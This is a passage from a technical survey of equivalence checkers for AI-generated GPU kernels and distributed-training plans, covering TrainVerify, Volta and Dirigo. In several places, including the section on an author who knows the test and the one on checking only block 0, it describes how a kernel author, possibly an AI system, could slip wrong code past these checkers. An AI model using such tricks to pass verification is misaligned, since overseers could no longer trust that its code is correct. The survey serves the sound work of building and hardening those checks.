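In practice, the test is probably much better than that. It compares every entry of the output, so it has many chances to catch a mistake that affects thousands of entries. Wu and colleagues saw no incorrect program pass, and they planned to add a final check with the full guarantee for the winning graph.

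Even that check would cover only the graph, and only over the real numbers. After the test, Mirage chooses memory layouts, orders the operations, places barriers and generates CUDA code, so a missing barrier in the final kernel would go unnoticed.

### When the author knows the test

An AI system that writes kernels might know exactly how the checker works. The bound still holds if the checker draws the random values after the system submits its program, because the bound applies to every nonzero polynomial of a given degree, including one chosen with the test in mind. But if the system could predict that a = 100, it could add a − 100 to the output, which would change the program without failing the test.

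An author who knows the prime in advance can also add terms to the output that are always zero modulo that prime, and the checker won't detect them. For 227, these include 227a and, by Fermat's little theorem, a²²⁷ − a. Neither contradicts the lemma, because 227a is the zero polynomial in this field, and a²²⁷ − a has degree 227, for which the bound is 1. The checker can prevent this by limiting the degree and the size of the coefficients, as Li and Wu do in their theorem. Drawing a large prime at random after submission also helps.

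Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass. The faulty replacement for a² + 2ab + b² passes about one test in 114, so an author who can keep resubmitting it will soon succeed. A search that tries thousands of candidates may also find a wrong one that passes by chance. The probability that at least one wrong program passes is at most the number of attempts times the bound for one attempt. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability that a mistake of degree 2 passes at least once in a billion attempts is less than one in a billion.

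### TrainVerify: splitting a model across GPUs

Large language models train on thousands of GPUs. Data parallelism gives each GPU a different part of the training batch, tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. Most large training runs combine all three. The GPUs have to exchange partial results, often through an all-reduce, which adds up their tensors and gives every GPU the total.

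*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 bugs specific to this kind of splitting in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, three systems for distributed training. With many such bugs, training seems normal and the damage may appear only weeks later. Comparing numbers does little to catch them, because splitting the work itself changes the rounding and no single device can run the full-size model as a reference.

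TrainVerify compares the graph of a training step on a single imaginary device with the graph of the same step on the whole cluster. Suppose the step multiplies the row [1, 2] by a column with entries 3 and 4, which gives 11. With tensor parallelism, one GPU computes 1 × 3 = 3, another computes 2 × 4 = 8, and an all-reduce adds the two. If the all-reduce is missing, the GPUs continue with 3 and 8 instead of 11. If it includes too many GPUs, the total also contains results from a different part of the batch.

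To cover all inputs, TrainVerify replaces the numbers with variables that stand for real numbers and runs both graphs symbolically. The graphs include the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's weights, as well as reported metrics such as the size of the gradients. Lu and colleagues had to rewrite each operator to accept variables, which took 32 hours for 40 operators.

TrainVerify also matches the pieces in the cluster's graph to the original tensors, using nnScaler's records of how it split each tensor, called the lineage. The lineage determines whether the pieces should equal the original when joined end to end, equal it when added up, or each be a full copy. In the example, the two partial results must add up to the original product.

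### Proving one stage at a time

A formula for a whole language model would be far too long for Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages at tensors with a recorded lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. It can work on many stages at once, because a later stage may assume an earlier stage's result before that result is proved. This isn't circular, since each stage depends only on earlier ones, and the plan passes only if every proof succeeds. However, TrainVerify would raise a false alarm on a correct plan that reaches the same final result through different intermediate values.

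A single stage can still involve millions of variables, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors to the smallest sizes it can find at which every operation still performs its full computation. For example, the summed axis in a matrix multiplication must keep at least two entries, or there would be nothing to add. TrainVerify keeps the number of axes unchanged, unlike TensorRight, which limits the number of axes and leaves their sizes unknown.

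The argument that small sizes suffice relies on the fact that most operators compute every output entry with the same formula, and the input positions they read shift linearly with the output position. For example, entry (i, j) of a matrix product always combines row i of the first matrix with column j of the second. The starting point and one step along each axis determine a linear shift.

Z3 therefore proves that the two graphs agree, for all inputs, at every position whose indices are 0 or 1. Since they agree at the starting point, both use the same formula, up to the order of its inputs. They also agree one step along each axis, which means that both shift in the same way and so agree everywhere. For sums and similar operations, Lu and colleagues use induction to extend agreement on two entries to any larger number of entries.

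For example, the programs y[i] = x[i] and y[i] = x[2i] agree at position 0 but not at position 1, so the small check distinguishes them. It would not distinguish x[i] from x[i²], which agree at both positions and first differ at position 2. The proof excludes such cases because i² is not linear. Embedding layers, which look up rows of a table, and operations that pick the k largest values also do not fit the pattern, so both need separate treatment. People write the shrinking rules for each operator by hand, and a mistaken rule could remove the case that fails.

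### Results on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Lu and colleagues used nnScaler to generate plans for six models. All six plans passed when checked on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
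| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

These times are short compared with weeks-long training runs. Because of the shrinking, they hardly depend on the batch size or layer width, but they grow with the number of layers and the degree of parallelism. The plans are realistic in scale but are not the ones Meta and DeepSeek used. nnScaler could not reproduce DeepSeek's official way of splitting the work for the 671B model, so that plan only approximates it.

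Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 known bugs from the three training systems, which they recreated in small plans for Llama 3 8B. TrainVerify detected each bug within a minute. It caught four in early checks on the order of operations or the shapes of tensors, and the other ten during the proofs.

TrainVerify also exposed three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, which its developers confirmed. In one, nnScaler split a text sequence across GPUs but not the table that encodes each token's position, so every GPU treated its piece as the beginning of a text. The other two broke nnScaler's own rules for graphs but did not change the results in the cases observed.

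### Outside the proof

TrainVerify assumes that the kernels, the communication libraries and the system's memory management are correct. Like TensorRight, it ignores rounding. Lu and colleagues list several types of bugs as out of scope, including updating only the bf16 copy of the weights when training also keeps a more precise one.

nnScaler also produces both graphs, including the single-device version that serves as the reference. If it misreads the model's code in the same way both times, the two graphs will agree and the error will pass.

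Some training systems save time by computing something slightly different from the exact computation. For example, a normalization layer may use averages from each GPU's share of the batch instead of the whole batch. TrainVerify lets the user replace such a shortcut with the exact computation before checking. The proof then shows that the rest of the plan is correct, but it does not bound how much the shortcut changes the result.

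Several other checkers use rewrite rules instead of symbolic execution. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names Aerify, Entangle and Scalify as the main examples. They use e-graphs, data structures that compactly store many equivalent versions of an expression. The checker repeatedly applies rules to both graphs and accepts them if it finds their outputs equivalent. Its verdict is only as reliable as its rules, and a missing rule can cause a false alarm. The paper therefore presents a method that discovers new rules during the check. The method compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks, whereas TrainVerify compares different ways of splitting a model.

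## Volta: comparing two GPU kernels in assembly code

Volta compares the code of two GPU kernels, whereas Mirage and TrainVerify compare graphs of operations and don't check the kernel code. Driscoll and colleagues presented Volta in October 2026 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages, as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It reads PTX assembly code, so it can handle kernels written in CUDA and other languages that compile to PTX.

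The user gives Volta a reference kernel, an optimized kernel, the grid size, the sizes and memory locations of the input tensors, and the output tensors to compare. The check does not depend on how the optimized kernel was produced. Volta first runs both kernels symbolically, which gives a formula for every output entry and reveals data races. It then decides whether the two formulas for each entry are equal over the real numbers.

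### Two ways to compute a softmax

Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the method with a softmax over four scores, x₀ to x₃. The plain kernel uses four threads. Each thread stores the exponential of its own score in a shared array, waits at a barrier, adds up all four entries and divides its own exponential by the total. Symbolic execution gives this formula for the first output:

y₀ = e^(x₀) / (((e^(x₀) + e^(x₁)) + e^(x₂)) + e^(x₃))

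FlashAttention uses a streaming version of softmax, which reads the scores one at a time and so can process a long row in tiles. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum d of e^(x − m) over the scores x read so far. When a new score v arrives, the kernel sets m′ = max(m, v), then replaces d with d·e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′) and m with m′. The first term rescales the old sum to the new maximum. After the last score, the output for each score x is e^(x − m)/d.

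With the scores 1, 3, 2 and 0, d is 1 after the first score. The second score raises the maximum from 1 to 3, so d becomes e^(−2) + 1. The last two scores add e^(−1) and e^(−3). The result is the plain kernel's total, e + e³ + e² + 1, divided by e³.

For arbitrary scores, let M₁ = max(x₀, x₁), M₂ = max(M₁, x₂) and M₃ = max(M₂, x₃). The streaming kernel's first output is then:

y₀ = e^(x₀ − M₃) / D, where
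D = ((e^(x₀ − M₁) + e^(x₁ − M₁))·e^(M₁ − M₂) + e^(x₂ − M₂))·e^(M₂ − M₃) + e^(x₃ − M₃)

This equals the plain formula, because the intermediate maxima cancel when D is multiplied out. In the first term, for example, the exponents add up to (x₀ − M₁) + (M₁ − M₂) + (M₂ − M₃) = x₀ − M₃. Every term of D therefore contains the factor e^(−M₃), and so does the numerator. Dividing cancels that factor and leaves the plain formula.

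The cancellation works for any values of M₁, M₂ and M₃, so subtracting the smallest score instead of the largest would also give a correct softmax over the real numbers, though it could overflow in floating-point arithmetic.

### Structured CTAs

Volta can turn a kernel into formulas only if the kernel is regular enough. Driscoll and colleagues call such kernels structured CTAs, after "cooperative thread array", NVIDIA's term for a thread block. The number of blocks, the number of threads per block and the tensor sizes must be fixed before the check. Every branch a thread takes, and every address it reads or writes, must depend only on these numbers and the thread's index.

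Volta requires that the contents of the tensors affect only the values the kernel computes. A kernel can take a maximum, because Volta can treat it as a single arithmetic operation. It cannot look up row k of a table if k is an input, because the address would then depend on the data.

Volta enforces these conditions during execution by stopping with an error if a kernel branches on a value that contains an input variable or uses such a value as an address. Volta can handle an index that a thread stores in memory and reads back, because it keeps the index's exact value. The race checker FaialAA treats such an index as unknown and can raise a false alarm.

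The share of kernels that qualify varies by field. Driscoll and colleagues cite a study in which 52 of 76 sample programs from NVIDIA's CUDA development kit accessed the same memory locations for every input. They also cite Weft, an earlier race detector that makes the same assumptions. All 26 scientific computations in the Weft study satisfied them.

### Finding races and deadlocks

Volta runs the threads of a block one at a time, starting with thread 0, and moves to the next when the current thread reaches a barrier or finishes. When all the threads that a barrier requires have arrived, Volta releases them and continues.

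For each memory location, Volta records the last thread to write it and the threads that have read it. It also records which threads have synchronized with each of them since that access. A thread may read a location only if it has synchronized with the last writer. To write, it must also have synchronized with every earlier reader.

Suppose the plain softmax kernel lacks its barrier. Volta runs thread 0 first, and thread 0 reads all four entries of the shared array. Thread 1 then writes entry 1 without having synchronized with thread 0, so Volta reports a race.

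Volta keeps these records for individual pairs of threads because some barriers synchronize only some of a block's threads. A tensor-core instruction, for instance, synchronizes the 32 threads of one warp. Most earlier verifiers for GPU code support only barriers for the whole block, so they cannot handle kernels that use tensor cores.

If every remaining thread is waiting and no barrier can open, Volta reports a deadlock. This happens, for example, if thread 0 waits at a barrier for threads 0 and 1, while thread 1 waits at a different barrier for threads 0, 1 and 2. Each barrier needs a thread that is stuck at the other. Some GPUs may let certain such combinations continue, but Volta rejects them all.

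Driscoll and colleagues prove that Volta finds every data race in a structured CTA, unless a deadlock stops execution first. They also prove that every race it reports can occur under some order of execution. These checks take time proportional to the number of instructions executed.

### Why one order of execution is enough

Volta tries only one of the many orders in which a real GPU can interleave the threads' instructions. Two threads with only ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a block usually has at least 128 threads.

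The justification is confluence, which means that if two runs of the same program start in the same state and proceed in different orders, both can continue to a common state. When two threads are each ready to execute one instruction, the order makes no difference if the instructions access different locations or both only read. If they access the same location and at least one writes, both orders lead to a race error. Barriers also open at the same points in every run, because control flow does not depend on the data. Driscoll and colleagues prove confluence for single steps and then extend the proof to whole runs.

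If Volta's one run finishes without a race or deadlock, every other thread order produces the same formulas. If the run deadlocks, no other order can finish normally.

Driscoll and colleagues checked confluence, Lemma 1 in the paper, in the proof assistant Agda. They proved the theorems built on it, including the soundness of the whole method, by hand. The Agda proof concerns a miniature language with arithmetic, reads, writes and barriers. It does not cover Volta's own Rust code or how that code interprets each PTX instruction.

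### Deciding whether two formulas are equal

For formulas without exponentials or division, the second phase is simple in principle. Volta subtracts one formula from the other, multiplies everything out and collects like terms. The two formulas are equal for all real inputs exactly when every coefficient of the resulting polynomial is zero.

Driscoll and colleagues prove that the same approach works for sums of the form

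p₁·e^(h₁) + p₂·e^(h₂) + … + pₘ·e^(hₘ)

where every p and every h is a polynomial in the inputs. If no two of the exponents h are the same, the sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero.

If p(x)·e^(x²) + q(x)·e^x = 0 for polynomials p and q, then dividing by e^(x²) gives p(x) + q(x)·e^(x − x²) = 0. As x grows, e^(x − x²) shrinks faster than any polynomial q can grow, so the second term approaches zero, and p(x) must approach zero too. Only the zero polynomial does this, so p is zero. That leaves q(x)·e^x = 0, and since e^x is never zero, q must also be zero.

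With more terms, the proof repeats this step, each time dividing by the exponential that grows fastest. It first moves constants out of the exponents, for example by writing e^(x+1) as e·e^x, because otherwise two exponentials could grow at the same rate. For several variables, the proof restricts the formula to a randomly chosen line through the origin. Different exponents almost surely remain different on that line, so the single-variable argument applies.

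Only the proof uses randomness. Volta itself multiplies out the formulas, groups the terms by exponent and checks that all the coefficients cancel. For example, (e^x + 1)² − e^(2x) − 1 simplifies to 2e^x, and the remaining coefficient of 2 shows that the formula is not always zero.

Within this class the procedure is complete, meaning it raises no false alarms. When it finds two formulas unequal, they differ on some real input. It also has no probability of error, unlike the random test that Li and Wu developed for Mirage.

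Softmax goes beyond the class in two ways. One is division, which Volta handles by checking whether a/b equals c/d by comparing a·d with b·c. The August version of the paper by Driscoll and colleagues adds that Volta first tries a shortcut, checking whether the fractions differ only by a factor common to the numerator and denominator, such as e^(−M₃).

Softmax also contains maxima. Volta sorts the arguments of a maximum, removes duplicates and flattens nested maxima, so max(max(x₀, x₁), x₂) and max(x₂, max(x₁, x₀)) become the same expression. This is enough for softmax, where the maxima cancel, but the completeness proof does not cover maxima. For instance, the published procedure has no way to show that max(x, 0) + min(x, 0) equals x, so a kernel that relied on this could cause a false alarm. The proof also excludes exponentials inside exponentials, as in a softmax of a softmax.

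The number of terms can grow exponentially when Volta multiplies out products of sums. The product (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(aₙ + bₙ) has 2ⁿ terms, which is over a million for n = 20. Driscoll and colleagues argue that machine-learning kernels rarely multiply so many sums together. In an ordinary matrix multiplication, each output entry is already a sum of simple products. A kernel that multiplied three 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a row would be much harder to check, because each output entry would expand to 4,096², or almost 17 million, terms.

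### What Volta has checked

Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on kernels written by people, language models and a compiler. The times in the table cover symbolically executing both kernels and comparing every output entry in one block. Volta used a single processor core.

| Optimized kernels | Origin | Verdict | Seconds per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, versions 1–4 | NVIDIA tutorial | equivalent | under 0.005 |
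| Sum of 128 numbers, versions 5–7 | NVIDIA tutorial | rejected for races | at most 0.0005 |
| Matrix multiplication, 7 versions | tutorial by Simon Boehm | equivalent | 121–135 |
| FlashAttention, 3 versions | handwritten | equivalent | 158–163 |
| Attention with a causal mask, 4 versions | handwritten | equivalent | 4–12 |
| 2D convolution | language model | equivalent | 46 |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 versions | Claude Code | equivalent | 42–53 |
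| Matrix multiplication, 3 tile sizes | TileLang compiler | equivalent | 4–79 |

The last three versions in the NVIDIA tutorial rely on implicit synchronization within a warp, and Volta rejected exactly those three. Boehm's tutorial starts with a kernel that reaches 1% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library, and ends with one that reaches 95%. In that test, each block computes 4,096 output entries, each a sum of 4,096 products.

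The FlashAttention kernels use 128 threads, and two of the three versions run on tensor cores. The reference kernel computes the same attention head in a single thread. Matching the plain softmax to the streaming one takes Volta most of the checking time. The tests with a causal mask, which hides later positions in a text, compare kernels that skip the hidden blocks with kernels that multiply by a matrix of zeros and ones. Both approaches produce identical formulas, so comparing them takes at most 0.13 seconds.

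Researchers at Stanford had obtained the convolution kernel from a language model after 13 rounds of optimization. It ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. The model had turned the convolution into a matrix multiplication on tensor cores. The resulting kernel's PTX code is nearly three times as long as the reference's.

While verifying this kernel, Driscoll and colleagues found a fault that testing may not reveal. In their example, 64 threads read from a shared array with only 48 entries, and the code ignores the 16 extra values. On the three generations of GPUs they tried, the invalid reads returned zeros and caused no crash. NVIDIA's debugging tool, Compute Sanitizer, may not detect them either. Volta raises an error because nothing guarantees that future GPUs will tolerate such reads.

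In the TileLang test, the compiler generated two kernels for each matrix multiplication, one with tensor cores and one without, and Volta compared them. A mismatch would have pointed to a compiler bug. Volta also found known races in five kernels from Megatron-LM and the molecular simulation library OpenMM. It found none in the developers' corrected versions.

All the faults in these experiments were races or invalid reads, so they provide little evidence of how often Volta catches a wrong formula in practice. Vu and Tan (2026) gave Volta a harder test, using 82 bugs that RACER, their own symbolic checker for PTX, had found in widely used GPU libraries. Volta detected nine of them. The comparison favors RACER, since the set contains only bugs that RACER helped to find. But the bugs are real, and RACER also covers features that Volta doesn't, such as interactions between blocks.

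### The comparison with Z3

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary SMT solver could replace their decision procedure. They gave Z3 the formulas for one output entry from each of 26 comparisons. Z3 solved all 18 that contained no exponentials, each within 50 milliseconds.

The other eight involved attention. Z3 solved the five in which the two formulas were already identical after symbolic execution. On the three FlashAttention kernels, it returned "unknown" after three seconds. Driscoll and colleagues then supplied the rule that e^x·e^y = e^(x+y), which the softmax proof depends on. Z3 ran for more than five minutes on each kernel and again stopped without solving it.

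Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first output entry of each FlashAttention kernel, but about 0.09 seconds for a typical entry. The 64 outputs in a row share the same softmax total, so Volta simplifies it once and reuses the result, while Z3 repeats this work for every entry. On matrix multiplication, Z3 is faster for a single entry, at around 50 milliseconds against about 400 for Volta, but slower over a whole tile, where Volta's typical time per entry falls to 18 milliseconds.

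### Only one block

Volta compares block 0 of the reference kernel with block 0 of the optimized kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way. Its soundness theorem covers one pair of blocks, so a verdict about the whole kernel depends on that assumption.

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows and each block handles 64. The first 15 blocks are full, but the last one has only 40 rows, so the kernel needs extra code to avoid writing past the end of the matrix. An error in that code would affect only the last block, so checking block 0 would not reveal it.

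An author could exploit this by making the kernel compute something else whenever the block index is greater than zero. Such a branch does not depend on the tensors' contents, so the kernel would still be a structured CTA. Checking every pair of blocks would catch this, and the checks could run in parallel on many machines. Driscoll and colleagues warn that this might still take too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

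Even then, each block of the optimized kernel would have to do the same job as the corresponding block of the reference. This excludes optimizations that change the number of blocks or move work between them. One common optimization of this kind splits each long sum in a matrix multiplication among several blocks, then adds up the partial results.

Volta requires the reference to be a GPU kernel too. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), which presents a checker called Dirigo, points out that Volta cannot directly compare a kernel with PyTorch code.

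### Missing operations

Volta does not support square roots or trigonometric functions. Square roots are defined only for nonnegative numbers, so to support them the procedure would have to track which expressions can be negative. Without square roots, Volta cannot check standard normalization layers such as RMSNorm.

Volta also supports only barriers at which threads stop and wait. In many recent kernels, some threads fetch data while others compute, and a thread can signal that data is ready without stopping. Volta does not support asynchronous copies, which run in the background while the thread continues. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs rely heavily on such features for speed.

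In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) measured how requiring a proof from Volta affects kernel speed. They had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX for a Blackwell GPU. In one setup, a translation only had to pass numerical tests. In the other, Volta also had to prove it equivalent to the Triton reference. The fastest matrix multiplication ran at 1.03 times the speed of Triton's own output in the first setup and 0.24 times in the second. For FlashAttention, the figure fell from 1.37 to 0.78. The proof requirement made no difference for ReLU or matrix-vector multiplication.

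Costa and colleagues then extended Volta to cover asynchronous copies, the newer tensor-core instructions and more kinds of barrier. The extended version verified the model's unrestricted output for 10 of 12 common kernels, including RMSNorm, and for 6 of 10 kernels from recent papers. It still does not support atomic updates, in which several threads add to the same location in any order, or branches that depend on the input. The extension increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and Volta could model any of the new instructions incorrectly.

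### Changes of number format

PTX has instructions that convert a number from one floating-point format to another. Volta treats these conversions as having no effect, so a value has the same formula before and after. This lets Volta compare a 16-bit tensor-core kernel with a 32-bit reference, but it also means Volta can't detect any precision lost in the conversions.

Suppose the reference kernel adds 4,096 numbers in fp32, and the optimized kernel converts the running total to fp16 after every addition. If every input is 1, the optimized kernel's total stops at 2,048, because the next sum, 2,049, lies halfway between two fp16 numbers and rounds back to 2,048. The optimized kernel therefore returns half the correct answer. Volta would still accept the change, because both kernels compute x₁ + … + x₄₀₉₆ over the real numbers.

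Overflow also goes unnoticed, for instance when the total rises well above 65,504, the largest finite fp16 number.

Volta would accept a kernel that omits a correction for rounding, much like the XLA program that lost its rounding step. For example, programmers sometimes multiply 32-bit numbers on 16-bit tensor cores by splitting each number into a rounded 16-bit part and a small remainder, and multiplying both parts. Volta would accept a kernel that skips the remainder as equivalent to one that includes it.

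Driscoll and colleagues argue that guaranteed error bounds for reordered sums are not a useful alternative to real arithmetic, because contrived inputs can make the worst-case error enormous. Like Volta, the checker in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reads PTX, but it accepts two kernels only if they are bitwise equivalent, so it would reject most of the optimized kernels that Volta proved correct.

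## Dirigo and Gimlet's checker: comparing kernels with PyTorch code

Unlike Volta, Dirigo compares kernels directly with PyTorch code, which KernelBench and most developers use to define the correct result. *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, by Dirigo's developers Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, introduces the tool using the example of a real bug that random testing is very unlikely to expose.

The bug is in a kernel that an AI system wrote for a KernelBench task. The reference applies a convolution to a batch of images, takes the smallest value across 16 channels at each pixel, adds up the 64 pixels in each column, applies GELU and adds a bias. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero.

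The AI-written version computes the minimum and the sum in one kernel, with a block of 256 threads for each column. The first 64 threads each store one pixel's minimum in shared memory, and the others store zero. The kernel then repeatedly adds the second half of this array to the first half, shrinking it from 256 entries to 128 and then 64. The loop should run once more to leave 32 entries for a single warp to add up. Because it stops at 64, the warp adds up only half of the remaining entries, and the kernel ignores the lower half of every column.

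Every output therefore depends on only half the data it should, but the kernel still passes the test. With KernelBench's random inputs, the values after the convolution have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The smallest of 16 such values usually lies between −0.4 and −0.1. The sum of 32 of these minima is between −10 and −4, and the sum of all 64 is roughly twice that. GELU maps both sums to almost zero. For −7 and −14, for example, the results differ by less than 10^-10.

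The two programs' outputs would differ by more than KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2 only if the sum over half a column were above about −2.7. In the 400,000 outputs that Biberstein and colleagues sampled, this sum never rose above −3.7, and the programs never differed by more than 5 × 10^-4, a twentieth of the tolerance. Other inputs can produce a much larger error. If every value after the convolution were 0.1, the sums would be 3.2 and 6.4, and GELU would leave both nearly unchanged, so the outputs would differ by about 3.2.

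A stricter tolerance might have caught this bug. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a later variant of KernelBench's test that allows only 10^-4 for fp32. But a tolerance that strict also rejects correct kernels. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 10^-3 to 10^-4, GPT-5.5's pass rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute this mainly to long sums, where adding in a different order can cause errors close to 10^-4. Vu and Tan point out that a logical bug can produce an error smaller than the tolerance a correct kernel needs, and that more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

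### One output, every input

A test chooses one set of inputs and compares all the outputs. Dirigo chooses one output location and compares the two programs there for all inputs. Let S(H) be the sum of the minima over the first H pixels of a column. At the first output location, the comparison in the example is:

GELU(S(64)) + b = GELU(S(32)) + b ?

This output depends on only one bias b and 64 × 16 = 1,024 values from the convolution, so Z3 can search for values that make the two sides differ.

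Biberstein and colleagues' central assumption, which they call the output-space hypothesis, is that the likely bugs in tensor programs show up on few inputs but at many output locations. The faulty loop, for instance, affects every output but causes a visible error only on unusual inputs. If the hypothesis is right, checking a handful of locations finds most bugs. Checking every location gives a proof for the whole program.

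Dirigo restricts control flow and memory addresses in the same way as Volta, and also requires that the shapes of intermediate tensors not depend on the tensors' contents. All the tasks in KernelBench's three levels meet these conditions, and the compilers built into PyTorch and JAX impose similar ones.

### From a running program to a formula

Dirigo first runs both programs on a GPU and records every PyTorch operation, kernel launch and memory copy, along with each kernel's PTX code. It repeats this with different inputs to check that the record, or trace, stays the same. This tests that the trace is fixed but doesn't prove it, so Dirigo could miss a program that takes a different path only on rare inputs.

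Dirigo then merges the two traces. Both programs in the example start with the same convolution, so Dirigo drops it and treats its output as the input. If the remaining parts agree on every input, the complete programs agree too. The complete programs can also agree when the remaining parts don't, because a convolution might never produce the values on which those parts differ. Dirigo doesn't drop shared operations at the end, such as the GELU, because they often map different values to the same result.

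The kernel in the example runs on more than two million threads. Volta executes the threads of a block one by one, but Dirigo keeps the thread number and the block number as variables, so a single symbolic run can describe all the threads. When the code branches on the thread number, for example to give a zero to threads numbered 64 and above, Dirigo splits the threads into two groups and continues with each group separately. Half of the kernels in the study needed at most three groups, and 90% needed at most 15.

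At each barrier, Dirigo waits for all the groups and uses Z3 to check whether one thread could have read a shared entry while another was writing it. It also looks for reads and writes outside an array. The threads of a warp can pass values to each other without shared memory, and Dirigo treats these exchanges as barriers too.

NVIDIA's compiler replaces functions such as tanh with approximations, some of which choose between two formulas depending on the size of the input. Dirigo recognizes these approximations in the PTX code and restores the original function. Eleven patterns were enough for all the kernels in the study. Dirigo has predefined formulas for PyTorch's own operations.

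To check one output location, Dirigo works backward through the program, a step called back-projection. It first finds the thread that wrote the value by solving for the thread and block numbers that give the right address. In the example, this is thread 0 of the block responsible for that column. Filling in these numbers turns every array index in the formula into a constant. Dirigo then does the same for each value the formula uses, until only inputs remain. Z3 receives two formulas over the real numbers, without any addresses or thread numbers.

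If Z3 shows that no inputs make the formulas differ, the programs are equivalent at that location. If it finds such inputs, the difference may still be spurious. Dirigo passes tanh and similar functions to Z3 as uninterpreted functions, so a rewrite like the streaming softmax would presumably look like a bug unless someone added the rule for multiplying exponentials.

Dirigo therefore uses Z3 to search for inputs that cause a large difference, works out which inputs to the original programs would produce them, and runs both programs on the GPU. It reports a wrong computation only if the outputs differ.

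Dirigo's default check is more lenient than real-number equivalence. It treats two common formulas for GELU as the same function, although one only approximates the other, and it accepts CUDA's faster, less accurate versions of functions such as exp. Users can turn off both assumptions.

### 6,988 kernels that had passed their tests

Biberstein and colleagues tried Dirigo on the AI CUDA Engineer dataset, a public archive of AI-written kernels from Sakana AI. They took all 6,988 solutions that had passed the usual random tests for KernelBench's second level, which consists of short sequences of operations. Dirigo had two minutes per program for symbolic execution and four minutes for checking output locations.

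| Outcome | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 600 | 8.6% |
| Every checked location correct | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

Of the 3,941 programs that Dirigo could judge, 15% were buggy. The unsupported programs break one of Dirigo's assumptions or use PTX instructions that the prototype lacks, such as barriers for a single warp.

Dirigo found 374 of the 600 bugs during symbolic execution, before comparing any outputs. The other 226 programs computed something different from the reference. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer flagged about half of all the buggy programs, but almost none of those 226.

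| Kind of bug | Programs | Flagged by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Races and misplaced barriers | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty exchanges within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Reads or writes out of bounds, or reads of uninitialized memory | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |

Eighty of the programs in the first row rely on implicit synchronization within a warp, the outdated practice that Volta found in NVIDIA's tutorial. In the last row, 135 programs omit, add or reorder an operation; 79 have a wrong layout, thread assignment or reduction; and 12 use a wrong function or constant.

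Many programs in the dataset are near-duplicates. The 600 buggy programs cover 68 of the 100 tasks, but all 135 with a missing, extra or reordered operation come from three tasks. The 8.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI-written kernels in general are wrong.

For 221 programs, Z3 reported a difference that no GPU run confirmed. In some, Dirigo may have failed to find inputs that expose a real bug, and in others its model of the program may be wrong. If most of these differences are real, the number of wrong computations is almost twice as high as reported. The published breakdown doesn't show which of the four outcomes these programs fall under.

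Dirigo checked every output location for 1,646 of the 3,341 programs, about half, and so proved them equivalent under its model. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that checking every location would take less than an hour on 40 processor threads for 58% of the programs without a known bug, but up to seven years for some. Dirigo found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes, including the time to run and trace the programs.

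They estimate that even a version of Volta that accepted PyTorch operations as references could handle only about 242 of the 6,988 programs. Volta's block-by-block comparison would require a separate kernel for each operation, which the other programs don't have.

### Do bugs show up at most locations?

Dirigo exposed 218 of the 226 wrong computations at the first location it checked. When Biberstein and colleagues sampled more locations at random, 213 of the bugs appeared at every one. This fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence is limited because the 226 programs come from at most 13 tasks, so many of them probably share the same mistake.

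The sample is also biased toward the hypothesis, because it contains only bugs that Dirigo found. Dirigo would most likely have missed a bug that affects one output in a million and grouped the program with those whose checked locations were all correct. It can do this after checking as few as five locations. Only the 1,646 complete proofs rule out such bugs.

Two of the bugs it did find were rare, appearing at about 0.3% and 0.1% of locations. Checking five random locations would miss the rarer bug 99.5% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require checking about 3,000.

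Dirigo improves these odds by choosing which outputs to check first. It starts with those written by the first and last threads of the first and last blocks, and those at the boundary between two warps. Next it checks one output for each group of threads that takes a different path through the code, then the first and last entries of each output tensor, and finally a random sample. Dirigo found the two rare bugs after checking 32 and 1,289 locations in this order, but found neither when it checked 668 and 9,083 locations of the same programs in sequence.

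All of these bugs were presumably accidental, so the figures don't apply to faults that an author deliberately concentrates in a few outputs.

### Gimlet Labs' checker for Triton

Dirigo's prototype handles PyTorch and CUDA but not Triton. Gimlet Labs, a company that runs AI workloads on many kinds of chips and automatically generates kernels for them, is developing a checker that supports Triton. Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026) presented early results in *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* at the June 2026 ARRAY workshop on array programming. The checker compares a PyTorch baseline with an optimized version in PyTorch or Triton.

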